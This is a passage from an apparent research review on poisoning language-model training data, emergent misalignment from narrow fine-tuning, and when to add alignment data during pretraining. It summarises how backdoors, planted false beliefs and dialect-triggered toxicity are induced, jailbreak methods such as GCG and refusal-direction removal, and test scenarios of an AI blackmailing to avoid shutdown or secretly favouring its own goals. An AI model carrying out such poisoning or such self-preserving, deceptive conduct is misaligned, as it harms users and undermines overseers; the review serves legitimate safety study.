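In Graf and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the average shift in preferences grew gradually with the poisoning rate. That average may hide sudden changes in individual beliefs, since it can rise smoothly if different beliefs flip at different points. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text containing false claims and tested them along the way. The models' preferences tended to stay stable for a long time and then switch quickly to the false claim. Some claims took hold more easily than others, even on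 the same schedule.

When all of the added text was poisoned, a shift became visible after only about 100,000 tokens. That is less than a quarter of the text in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, but here the poison was not mixed with clean text. Even at poison ratios of 0.9 and 1.0, the models gave the planted answer only somewhat more than half of the time, peaking at about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Their earlier training seems to have partly limited the effect.

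### False medical claims in a large corpus

Medicine is a harder test because an ordinary corpus already contains a lot of text about it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on the Pile, a public corpus, with added articles of false medical advice. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the articles, which averaged 600 tokens. They then gave the models short, neutral openings about a condition or treatment and judged by hand whether the continuations could harm a patient.

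Their first six poisoned models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% was poison. Even 0.5% is about 157 million tokens, more than Zhang and colleagues used. These models produced much more misinformation on the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful text about medical concepts the attack did not target, according to Ars Technica's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* (2025).

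The researchers also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. The smallest share of poison that significantly increased harmful responses was 0.001%, which is about a million tokens, or somewhat under 2,000 articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8% and adds that scores on standard benchmarks did not change. (NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the attack as aimed at GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the poisoned models were the much smaller ones described here.)

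Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor using the same amount of poison in a corpus of about the same size, and one of their models also had 4 billion parameters. The backdoor was clearly effective with that amount of poison, whereas the medical poison changed only a small share of answers. The comparison is loose because the two scores measure different things, but it suggests that the same amount of poisoned text has a weaker effect when the behaviour has no trigger.

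Text in the corpus that contradicts the false claims is one likely reason. Ars Technica reports that the 60 medical topics in the study averaged well over 200,000 mentions each in the corpus. Even if all the poisoned articles had dealt with one such topic, ordinary mentions would have vastly outnumbered them. But most mentions don't contradict any particular false claim, so the amount of contradicting text was smaller than the number of mentions, and nobody has measured it.

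Alber and colleagues did not give these models instruction or preference training. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 0.1% poisoned data, making ten passes over 16,407 medical questions and answers. Its harmful output did not drop significantly, so correct text from the same field did not remove the false claims here. But the researchers call these tests rudimentary and say that results may differ for instruction-tuned models. The tests also don't rule out a moderate drop.

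### When an ordinary dialect is the trigger

Some behaviours fall between a backdoor and a general tendency. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped replies. The dialect acts as a trigger, but many people ordinarily write in it, so the bias would affect users who have never heard of the attack.

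The researchers fine-tuned chat models that had already finished training. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They mixed between 4 and 200 poisoned examples into about 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives the toxicity scores that an automatic classifier assigned to two Llama models' replies to prompts in the dialect.

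| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 2.4 |

These figures only partly support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that even minimal exposure significantly raises toxicity for the dialect. In the larger model, toxicity was lower with 4 and 40 poisoned examples than with none. When the number of poisoned examples stayed at 200 and the clean data grew almost fourfold, toxicity nearly tripled in the smaller model and fell by more than 90% in the larger one. With only one figure per condition, the results vary too much to tell whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters.

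Some of the behaviour also appeared without the trigger. With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000, the smaller model's toxicity on the same prompts in Standard American English rose from 0.3 to 11.5. The poisoned models answered hostile requests that the clean models refused, using slurs that did not appear in the poisoned data. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the poison weakened the models' safeguards, exposing biases learned in pretraining. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, so the poison may not have caused all of the change.

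### Narrow examples that change conduct broadly

The strongest evidence that small datasets can change a model's general behaviour also comes from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

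In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions in each. They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of bad advice caused misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. A model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

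Other researchers have since reproduced the effect across model families and datasets, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside those fields. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varies from question to question. The model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get bad answers, which suggests that the outcome depends on what the model had already learned.

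Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why so few examples have such a wide effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

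On this account, pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones, so the fine-tuning data doesn't have to teach malice from nothing. Strengthening one of the bad characters makes all 6,000 bad answers more likely at once, so gradient steps move the model in that direction, which strengthens the character's other habits too. Wang and colleagues found some further support for this when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. The model had only a score to learn from and no bad answers to copy, and it also became broadly misaligned.

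The effect was much harder to produce when the bad examples were mixed with good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) or 75% of the code answers (4,500) were bad. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments, around 50 poisoned examples planted a jailbreak backdoor despite an equal number of refusals. The trigger distinguished the poisoned examples from the refusals, whereas nothing in a health question indicates whether a good or a bad answer should follow, so the good and bad examples train the model towards opposite behaviours.

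A behavioural test can miss the start of this change. When 300 of the examples (5%) were bad, the models still scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature linked to misalignment was already substantially more active. Counting the examples needed to produce visible bad conduct may therefore overstate how many are needed to move a model towards it.

### What the cost depends on

Souly and colleagues put a fixed number of poisoned documents into the training data of models of different sizes, with more clean text for larger models, to make a trigger produce gibberish. No published study seems to have done the same for a behaviour without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on planted beliefs, but they used the same amount of clean text for every model. The other experiments varied the share of poisoned documents or were done in fine-tuning.

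| Experiment | Stage | Planted data | Other data in that stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, then SFT and DPO | About 100 million tokens on 100 comparisons | About 100 billion tokens of general text | Consistent lean towards planted answers |
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | About 1 million tokens | About 105 billion tokens of general text | 4.8% rise in harmful completions |
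| Abbas and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 4 to 200 examples | About 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary instructions | Erratic, with large rises at 200 |
| Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 6,000 examples | None | Broad misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues, health advice | Fine-tuning | 1,500 examples | 4,500 correct answers in the same field | Mild misalignment |

The amount of opposing text helps to explain the pattern, but its timing in training seems to matter too. GPT-4o had already been through safety training when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it, and much of that training opposed the conduct that emerged. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and that version became about as misaligned. Earlier safety training therefore gave no visible protection, while correct answers mixed in with the bad ones did. Pretraining is closer to the mixed datasets, because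 the model usually gets planted and opposing documents together. The 6,000 examples behind emergent misalignment are thus a poor estimate of how many the same change would take in pretraining.

The amount of poison needed also depends on the behaviour itself. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the question of whether more sophisticated objectives need more poison. It contrasts the 250 samples behind the gibberish backdoor with an experiment that planted a particular sentiment using a dataset made up entirely of covert poison. Those two cases differ in several ways, including whether there is a trigger, so they can't settle the question. The command-running backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* had a trigger but barely worked with 2,500 documents, so the lack of a trigger isn't the only thing that can make a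 behaviour harder to plant.

A preference between two printer brands is about as specific as an untriggered behaviour can be, and the poisoned chats had the same form as the test questions. Broader traits such as honesty or concern for a user's safety have to hold across subjects that the planted documents never mention. Emergent misalignment shows that behaviour can spread to subjects the planted data doesn't cover, and the medical experiment shows a milder version of this in pretraining.

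Wang and colleagues also found that good conduct can spread in this way. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment on the 44 prompts fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours remained above their original levels.

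These 140 or so examples are far fewer than the 6,000 insecure-code examples that caused the damage. But GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on the insecure code, so the good examples may mainly have restored conduct that earlier training had established. The result doesn't show how many documents it would take to establish that conduct initially.

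## Does alignment data work better early, late or throughout pretraining?

No single placement worked best in every test. Alignment data had the strongest effect on the values a model expressed when it was included throughout pretraining, but adding it only near the end was enough to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). In another experiment, the models that refused harmful requests most reliably had often trained on filtered text for a while first. Three groups published these direct comparisons in 2026, and each added a different kind of document.

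In all three experiments, the "early" alignment data started early and continued until the end of pretraining, so the experiments compared long exposure with late exposure. In the backdoor tests, by contrast, Souly and colleagues added a burst of poison to saved copies of the model from different points in a training run.

### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60% of the run

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, a model trained only on text without harmful pages. After that, it also trained on rewritten versions of those pages, which kept the useful facts but explained why the behaviour was dangerous. The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant declines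 a request and gives its reasons.

In one version of the experiment, harmful material also carried a warning tag at random positions in the text, and the model learned to predict this tag like any other token. SafeBeam, a safety-aware method for decoding (turning a model's probabilities into text), uses those predictions. It generates ten continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. In these tests, ordinary decoding drew each token from the ten most likely.

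With ordinary decoding, the base models that first saw safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining complied with harmful prompts least often, and the model that never saw any complied most often. The 20% and 60% models also did best after instruction tuning that included examples of refusals. With SafeBeam decoding, the model that had safety data from the beginning was the safest both before and after instruction tuning.

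The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. For ordinary decoding, they report the best starting point as 20% of the way through pretraining in the main text, 0% or 20% in the results caption, and 20% to 60% in the abstract. Only 20% appears in all three, so a short delay has the most support, but the evidence for preferring it to an immediate start is weak.

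The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the one that started at 0%, even though an immediate start had been an advantage with SafeBeam on plain harmful requests.

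Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts first, because safety lessons can then build on stable concepts. Their own measurements give this only mixed support. They trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' activations, and the classifiers did better the earlier safety data had started, especially when it included the tag. However, an immediate start did not produce the safest behaviour under ordinary decoding. SafeBeam relies directly on the model's internal distinction between safe and harmful text, which may be why it works best with an immediate start.

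The main weakness of the experiment is that an earlier start also means more safety data. The model that started at 0% had the altered mixture for all 600 billion tokens, the one at 20% for 480 billion and the one at 60% for 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. That rules out the idea that more is always better, but safety could still peak at an intermediate amount, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect.

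The differences could also be partly chance. The researchers report how much attack success varied across five samples of each model's answers, but that doesn't show how much it would vary between separately pretrained models. They found no sign that early safety data harms a model's abilities. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was 37.2% with an immediate start and 35.6% with a start at 60%. With ordinary decoding, the earlier starts led to slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests.

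### Documents about how AI systems behave

Even the latest start in that experiment left the last 40% of pretraining for safety data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested much later placements. They studied whether a model learns how to behave from descriptions of AI systems in its training data. If many of those descriptions show AI systems deceiving people or seizing power, a model that acts as an AI assistant might treat them as descriptions of itself.

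The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They mixed in synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. These included news articles, research papers and plot summaries. The system acts well in one set and badly in another, and each document explains why the system rejected the alternative.

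The models were tested on 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current system's goals. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the documents' effect extended to scenarios they didn't cover.

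Without synthetic documents, the base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the scenarios that the documents covered. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned ones raised it to 51%. On the textbook scenarios, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, and those about misaligned AI had no effect. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data had a smaller effect, lowering the rate on the covered scenarios to 31%.

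The researchers then put the models through identical SFT and DPO, using data from the Olmo 3 project. They tested the resulting models with several system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). When the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the good documents throughout pretraining chose misaligned options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had seen none.

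To test timing, they made two more models from the one pretrained without synthetic documents. One was trained on the good documents only during midtraining. The other finished midtraining normally, then was trained on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives the rates of misaligned choices on the covered scenarios.

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt |
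|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

In the base models, adding the documents later worked better, even though the two late models had seen only about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout did best, closely followed by the one with the extra stage. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding the documents late captures most of the benefit. Midtraining alone achieved about 81% of the full improvement with the "helpful, honest and harmless" system prompt, but only about 49% with no system prompt.

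Late documents also lost more of their effect during post-training. When told only that it was an AI assistant, the model with documents throughout pretraining chose misaligned options 12.4% of the time after post-training, about 3 points more than its base model. The midtraining model rose by 14 points to 20.2%, and the model with the extra stage rose by 13.5 points to 14.4%. The behaviour may have been more durable with documents throughout because exposure was longer or because there were more documents. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a model with just 500 million synthetic tokens spread over the whole run.

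Surprisingly, the extra stage had a longer-lasting effect than midtraining, even though it came last and used the same amount of synthetic text. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Late poison failed in Llama when the learning rate was approaching zero, but Tice and colleagues raised the rate back to its midtraining peak at the start of the extra stage. The synthetic documents were also far more concentrated than in midtraining, making up half of all tokens for about 240 steps instead of 1% for about 12,000. Backdoor poison became less effective when it was packed more densely, so either density doesn't have that effect here or something else outweighed it.

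Timing even reversed the effect of the documents about misaligned AI systems. After post-training, with no system prompt, the model that saw them throughout made misaligned choices 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model that saw none. The rate was 44.6% when the documents appeared only in midtraining and 45.7% when they appeared in the extra stage. The researchers suggest that a model that learns about bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. They could not explain why misalignment in the model that saw the documents throughout had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the share of these documents hadn't changed.

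These results come from one training run per condition, and the scenarios are short questions with two answer choices. A model that picks the right answer might still act badly in a long task. The safety examples in post-training also dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not with deception or power-seeking by the model. Post-training that targeted the same behavior as the documents might have narrowed or closed the gap between early and late placement.

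### Reflections on values throughout training

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of alignment data more closely and found a much larger advantage for starting early. They had another language model write short first-person comments on web pages, judging what each page said against a list of values. This list, which they call a constitution, has 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power.

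The comments, or reflections, averaged 53 tokens each. The researchers inserted them at random points in about 51 million documents, roughly a tenth of the total, so the reflections themselves made up about 0.55% of the training data. A special marker before each one indicated that the assistant was now speaking. Half of the annotated text came from pages that a classifier had flagged as harmful and half from ordinary pages. (The classifier was unreliable. When a stronger model rechecked 975 pages rated as severely harmful, it judged 61% of them harmless.)

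The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the reflections throughout, one only in the final stage, and one throughout and then again in the final stage. Two comparison models trained without them, and one of these also learned nothing from the flagged pages. All of them then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the voice of the reflections and cited articles of the constitution.

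The researchers tested the models' values with 678 questions about everyday situations, each with four plausible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. They also used dilemmas in which an AI system chooses between two actions, such as reporting that a drug trial's results were fabricated or hiding this so that patients keep getting the drug. The reflections never dealt directly with such dilemmas.

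The models that had seen reflections throughout did best on both tests. In the dilemmas, they chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model that had seen reflections only at the end, and 18 points less often than the one that had seen none. Late reflections therefore brought no improvement on this test. The models trained on reflections throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others favoured learning and creativity.

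Every model trained with reflections, however, resisted jailbreaks better than those trained without them. The model trained on them only at the end did as well as the one trained on them throughout, or slightly better. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

The advantage of early reflections also grew with scale. On the dilemmas, it was about 4 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 in the larger models. On the hardest third of the constitution questions, it grew from about 7 points to 14, but on the full set it hardly changed. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but the evidence compares only two scales. The larger models also had about five times as many annotated documents, so model size, training length and the number of reflections all increased together.

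### Was the late model at a disadvantage?

Although the reflections were matched, the late model trained on about 700 of them per step, compared with about 200 per step over the whole run for the early model. Minder and colleagues put each annotated document in a separate sequence, which left much of the space empty. To fit in all 51 million documents, they had to extend the final stage from about 25,000 steps to 72,895. If having more reflections per step weakens their effect, as it did with backdoor poison, this difference would favour the early model.

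A small learning rate doesn't explain the result. The rate fell linearly from its peak to zero over the final stage, so it averaged half the peak. The formula given earlier for how much of an update remains at the end of training even favours late placement here. It gives an average of about 36% for steps in the late stage and about 20% for steps spread over the whole run.

The models also differed in whether they learned the web pages and reflections together, although the total text learned was the same, according to the researchers. The early model learned to predict each page and its reflection together. The late model had already learned from the pages without reflections, and when it saw them again, it trained only on the reflections, with the pages as context.

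One of their smaller experiments suggests that reflections help little unless the model also learns from the harmful pages they judge. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on reflections throughout pretraining, but not on the harmful pages. It did little better on the constitution questions than a model that had never seen a reflection. Some of the apparent benefit of starting early may therefore come from learning a page and a judgement of it at the same time, which a developer could in principle also do late. The comparison isn't exact, because the model in the smaller experiment never learned from the harmful pages, while the late model had learned from them before it saw any reflections.

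When asked to answer with a letter, these small models picked the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it was, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each letter and rotated the options to cancel out the bias. They also found that only 43% of the original risk labels on the dilemmas were clearly correct, and used only those. The models ranked the same with the full set, which makes it less likely that the choice of labels produced the result.

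### Post-training has to match

Values learned from early reflections did not automatically appear in the finished assistant. When Minder and colleagues replaced the SFT answers with the original ones from public datasets, the early model lost its advantage on the dilemmas. As in Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment, the model already knows many characters from pretraining, and post-training has to connect the assistant with the one who wrote the reflections. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding.

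To check that the values came from pretraining, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, and did this separately for each of five articles. A model without reflections in pretraining never cited the removed article. The early model cited it at 21% of its usual rate on average, and cited four of the five at least sometimes. It had learned about those articles only from web pages but applied them in ordinary conversation.

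Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% had little effect on either test of values, and the early models stayed ahead at every share. Jailbreak resistance improved sharply when any safety examples were included, then levelled off once they made up around 5% of the data. This is roughly what we would expect if post-training teaches refusals directly, while values on unfamiliar questions depend more on what the model learned earlier.

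The post-training here used only SFT, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues say they don't know whether persona binding would survive reinforcement learning. This gap is important for current commercial models because some developers now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Does early exposure protect against later fine-tuning?

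Starting early might make what the model learns harder to remove in later training. Minder and colleagues support early exposure by citing two other 2026 papers, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* by Baek and colleagues and one by Feng and colleagues. By their summary, including specialised data in pretraining helps a model adapt to that field and withstand later fine-tuning. That fits the idea that long exposure makes learning last, but the finding is about knowledge of a field and may not apply to good conduct.

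The researchers also fine-tuned the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material unrelated to values. All models then did worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, though the models with early exposure still scored higher than the others. But early exposure gave no clear protection against harmful requests. The share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training brought that share back to about 2% in every model.

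They found a similar split when they removed a single direction in the models' activations that other researchers had shown controls much of a model's refusal behaviour. Jailbreak resistance collapsed in all models, but the early models still had the best scores on values. Refusals seem to be fairly shallow regardless of when the alignment data was added, and the benefit of long exposure lies mostly in other behaviour.

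Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, got stronger protection by teaching a model to check its own text as it writes and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. For the training data, they split web pages into segments of up to about 100 words and added a short verdict after each one on whether it was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. They ended the text after any unsafe verdict.

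Researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, giving one model safety verdicts on responses in both pretraining and post-training and the other only in post-training. The model that saw verdicts in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other, although slightly more of its warnings were wrong. Both models kept the ability to recognise unsafe responses after fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the model that saw verdicts only in post-training soon lost it, while the other mostly kept it.

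This protection depended on measures taken by whoever runs the model. In the main tests, the researchers mixed about 30 of their own examples into the attacker's data and began each answer with a cue that prompted the model to give a verdict. Without these measures, the attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning rose from 0% to 20.75%, and the rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. An attacker who can download the model and run it themselves would face neither measure.

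The experiment doesn't show whether the verdicts have to start early, because every pretraining run that included them did so throughout. The model trained on verdicts in both stages also saw far more of them than the other model. Li and colleagues found that with post-training alone, larger models were better at recognising unsafe text, up to 4 billion parameters. They suggest, but did not test, that adding verdicts in a later part of pretraining might be enough for still larger models.

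### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when refusals and values are considered separately. Minder and colleagues found that late data was enough for refusals but not for values. They used the same models and the same reflections for both, so neither scale nor the type of document can explain the difference. Sam and colleagues measured mainly refusals, and with ordinary decoding, starting safety data 60% of the way through pretraining was often among the safest options. Both experiments suggest that a model doesn't need safety data in the first part of pretraining to refuse harmful requests. Post-training teaches refusals directly, so they depend less on long exposure during pretraining.

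This doesn't resolve the conflict over dilemmas. Tice and colleagues also asked models to choose between an acceptable and a risky action by an AI system, and late documents worked well on that test. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections had no effect on such choices. If only timing mattered, we would expect such similar tests to give the same result.

The most likely reason is that the documents differ in how directly they teach the tested behaviour. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each scenario they covered, showing an AI system considering the bad option and rejecting it. A model can learn that pattern quickly, even at the end of training. The reflections were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to generalise from them to how an AI system should act in a situation they never described. Generalising in this way may require a wide range of examples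 over a long period.

The textbook scenarios provide a small check on this idea because no documents covered them. On these scenarios, midtraining alone achieved about 39% of the full improvement with no system prompt and 74% with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, compared with 49% and 81% on the covered scenarios. Late placement therefore lost slightly more when the test was further from the documents, as expected if the idea is right. But the differences are small, and the textbook scenarios involved much the same dangers as the others.

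Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about AI in midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about specific scenarios, even though one of the fiction sets contained more tokens. The researchers think that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't generalize from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions. They did not try the stories throughout pretraining, so it is unknown whether longer exposure would have helped.

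The way the documents refer to the assistant could matter too. Those by Tice and colleagues describe "AI" by name, so a model told it is an AI assistant can apply them immediately. The reflections come from an unnamed speaker introduced by a marker, and post-training has to teach the model that this speaker is the assistant. This helps explain why the effect of Tice and colleagues' documents survived general-purpose post-training, while the effect of the reflections depended on matching post-training. It doesn't explain why late reflections failed, because the late model also had matching post-training.

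Model size is a weaker explanation. The advantage of early reflections grew with model size, but Tice and colleagues used the largest models in any of these experiments, and late documents worked well in them. If size alone made models harder to change at the end of pretraining, theirs should have been the most resistant. Larger models may instead be better at drawing general lessons from indirect material, and so gain more from seeing it for longer.

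The comparisons also differ in how much alignment data the late models received. Tice and colleagues gave theirs a tenth as much, which makes the late models' success more impressive and means that the remaining advantage of long exposure may partly reflect the extra data. Sam and colleagues also gave late starters less data, yet these models often did best. Only Minder and colleagues showed the same reflections to the early and late models, and early exposure had its clearest advantage in their experiment. This makes the experiment the best evidence that timing matters for values, despite the differences in how the late stage worked.

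A developer can use alignment data both throughout pretraining and again at the end. The model trained on the reflections both ways was among the best on values, and it resisted jailbreaks better than the model trained on them throughout but not again at the end. Part of this may be due to repetition, because its training included every reflection twice. Adding the data only at the end still takes less compute, because a developer can try several versions on an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining.

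None of these results shows that the earliest documents matter most. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the "early" model also saw about 5 million annotated documents in the last tenth of pretraining, while its learning rate was falling. Its advantage may have come from steady repetition, with the first few billion tokens contributing little. If alignment data stopped after the first quarter of a run, its effect might fade, as the effect of the inserted passages did in *Hubble*.

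## How little alignment data might be enough?

Nobody knows, because researchers who add alignment data to pretraining have mostly picked an amount in advance instead of looking for a minimum. The case for expecting a small number comes from the poisoning experiments and has four steps:

1. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, however much other text the model trains on.
2. Models learn alignment data in much the same way.
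3. What a model learns in pretraining survives post-training.
4. Therefore a few hundred or a few thousand alignment documents, placed at the right point in training, could be enough to improve how the finished model behaves.

The claim about backdoors is well supported for those that make a model produce gibberish, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The support is much weaker for complex behaviours, since the backdoor that ran an attacker's command worked on only a fifth of prompts with about 100 million tokens of poison.

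It also combines two ideas, that few documents are enough and that the number needed doesn't grow with the corpus. Alignment data might share one of these properties without the other. Teaching a model a good habit might take 10 million documents at any scale, or 300 in a small corpus and 30,000 in one a hundred times larger.

### How alike are backdoors and good conduct?

A model learns from every document by the same procedure, so in one sense it must learn alignment data the same way it learns a backdoor. But the argument holds only if a similar number of alignment documents would have a similar effect, and there is little evidence that it would.

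The best support comes from how some planted documents work. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, and the finished assistant later acted on it. Tice and colleagues' descriptions of AI systems work in a similar way. The researchers call this out-of-context learning, in which a model absorbs statements in training and applies them in quite different situations.

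The main difference is that an invented trigger appears in no other training text, while alignment documents compete with everything else an ordinary corpus says about AI. Tice and colleagues repeated their experiments after removing most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. If that text had been the main obstacle, the alignment documents should have worked much better without it.

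The alignment documents worked only a little better in the filtered corpus than in the unfiltered one, and not always. When the documents were added only in midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned option 2.3% of the time with the filtered corpus and 6.0% with the unfiltered one. After post-training, with no system prompt, the rates were 20.4% and 24.2%. When the documents were included throughout training, the filtered version did slightly worse, at 15.6% against 13.2%. But these models all saw at least half a billion tokens of alignment documents, which may have been enough to outweigh any opposing text, while a few hundred documents might not be.

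Some evidence suggests that the effects of alignment data survive post-training, but again this evidence covers only large amounts. When Tice and colleagues used a tenth as much text and added it later, in midtraining, post-training undid more of its effect, which could be due to the smaller amount or the later timing. An amount that is just enough to change a base model may be too little to change the finished assistant. The timing experiments also give conflicting results about the best placement, so a developer with only a few hundred documents wouldn't know when in training to use them.

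### Billions of tokens against 420,000

Existing experiments with alignment data have used far more text than the poisoning results suggest might be needed. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens when they spread their documents throughout training, about 13,000 times the 420,000 tokens in 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. Minder and colleagues' reflections totaled 2.7 billion tokens, about 6,400 times as many as those 250 documents.

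These ratios don't measure how much alignment data a model needs, because neither group looked for a minimum. Tice and colleagues ask whether a fixed quantity would be enough, because poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents, but they leave the question open.

The totals also cover many situations. Tice and colleagues wrote documents for 2,671 scenarios, so if they divided the text evenly, each scenario received about 2 million tokens, or five times the 420,000. In the midtraining-only run, each received about 187,000, less than half of the 420,000, and that was enough to lower misaligned choices on those scenarios from 45% to 6% in the base model. Counted per scenario, alignment seems to take about as little data as a backdoor.

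This calculation underestimates the data needed, however, because documents about one scenario probably helped with the others. The same run lowered misaligned choices from 40% to 4% on the textbook scenarios, even though none of the documents covered them. The model may have learned a single general tendency from all 500 million tokens, or several narrower ones from parts of them. Each tendency could therefore have taken anywhere from 187,000 to 500 million tokens to learn.

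### What happens when the amount changes

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's work to stop Claude models from blackmailing people in test scenarios. In these tests, the model learns that someone plans to shut it down and that it could prevent this by threatening to reveal a secret. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on different amounts of text about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. They then fine-tuned every model on the same general chat data.

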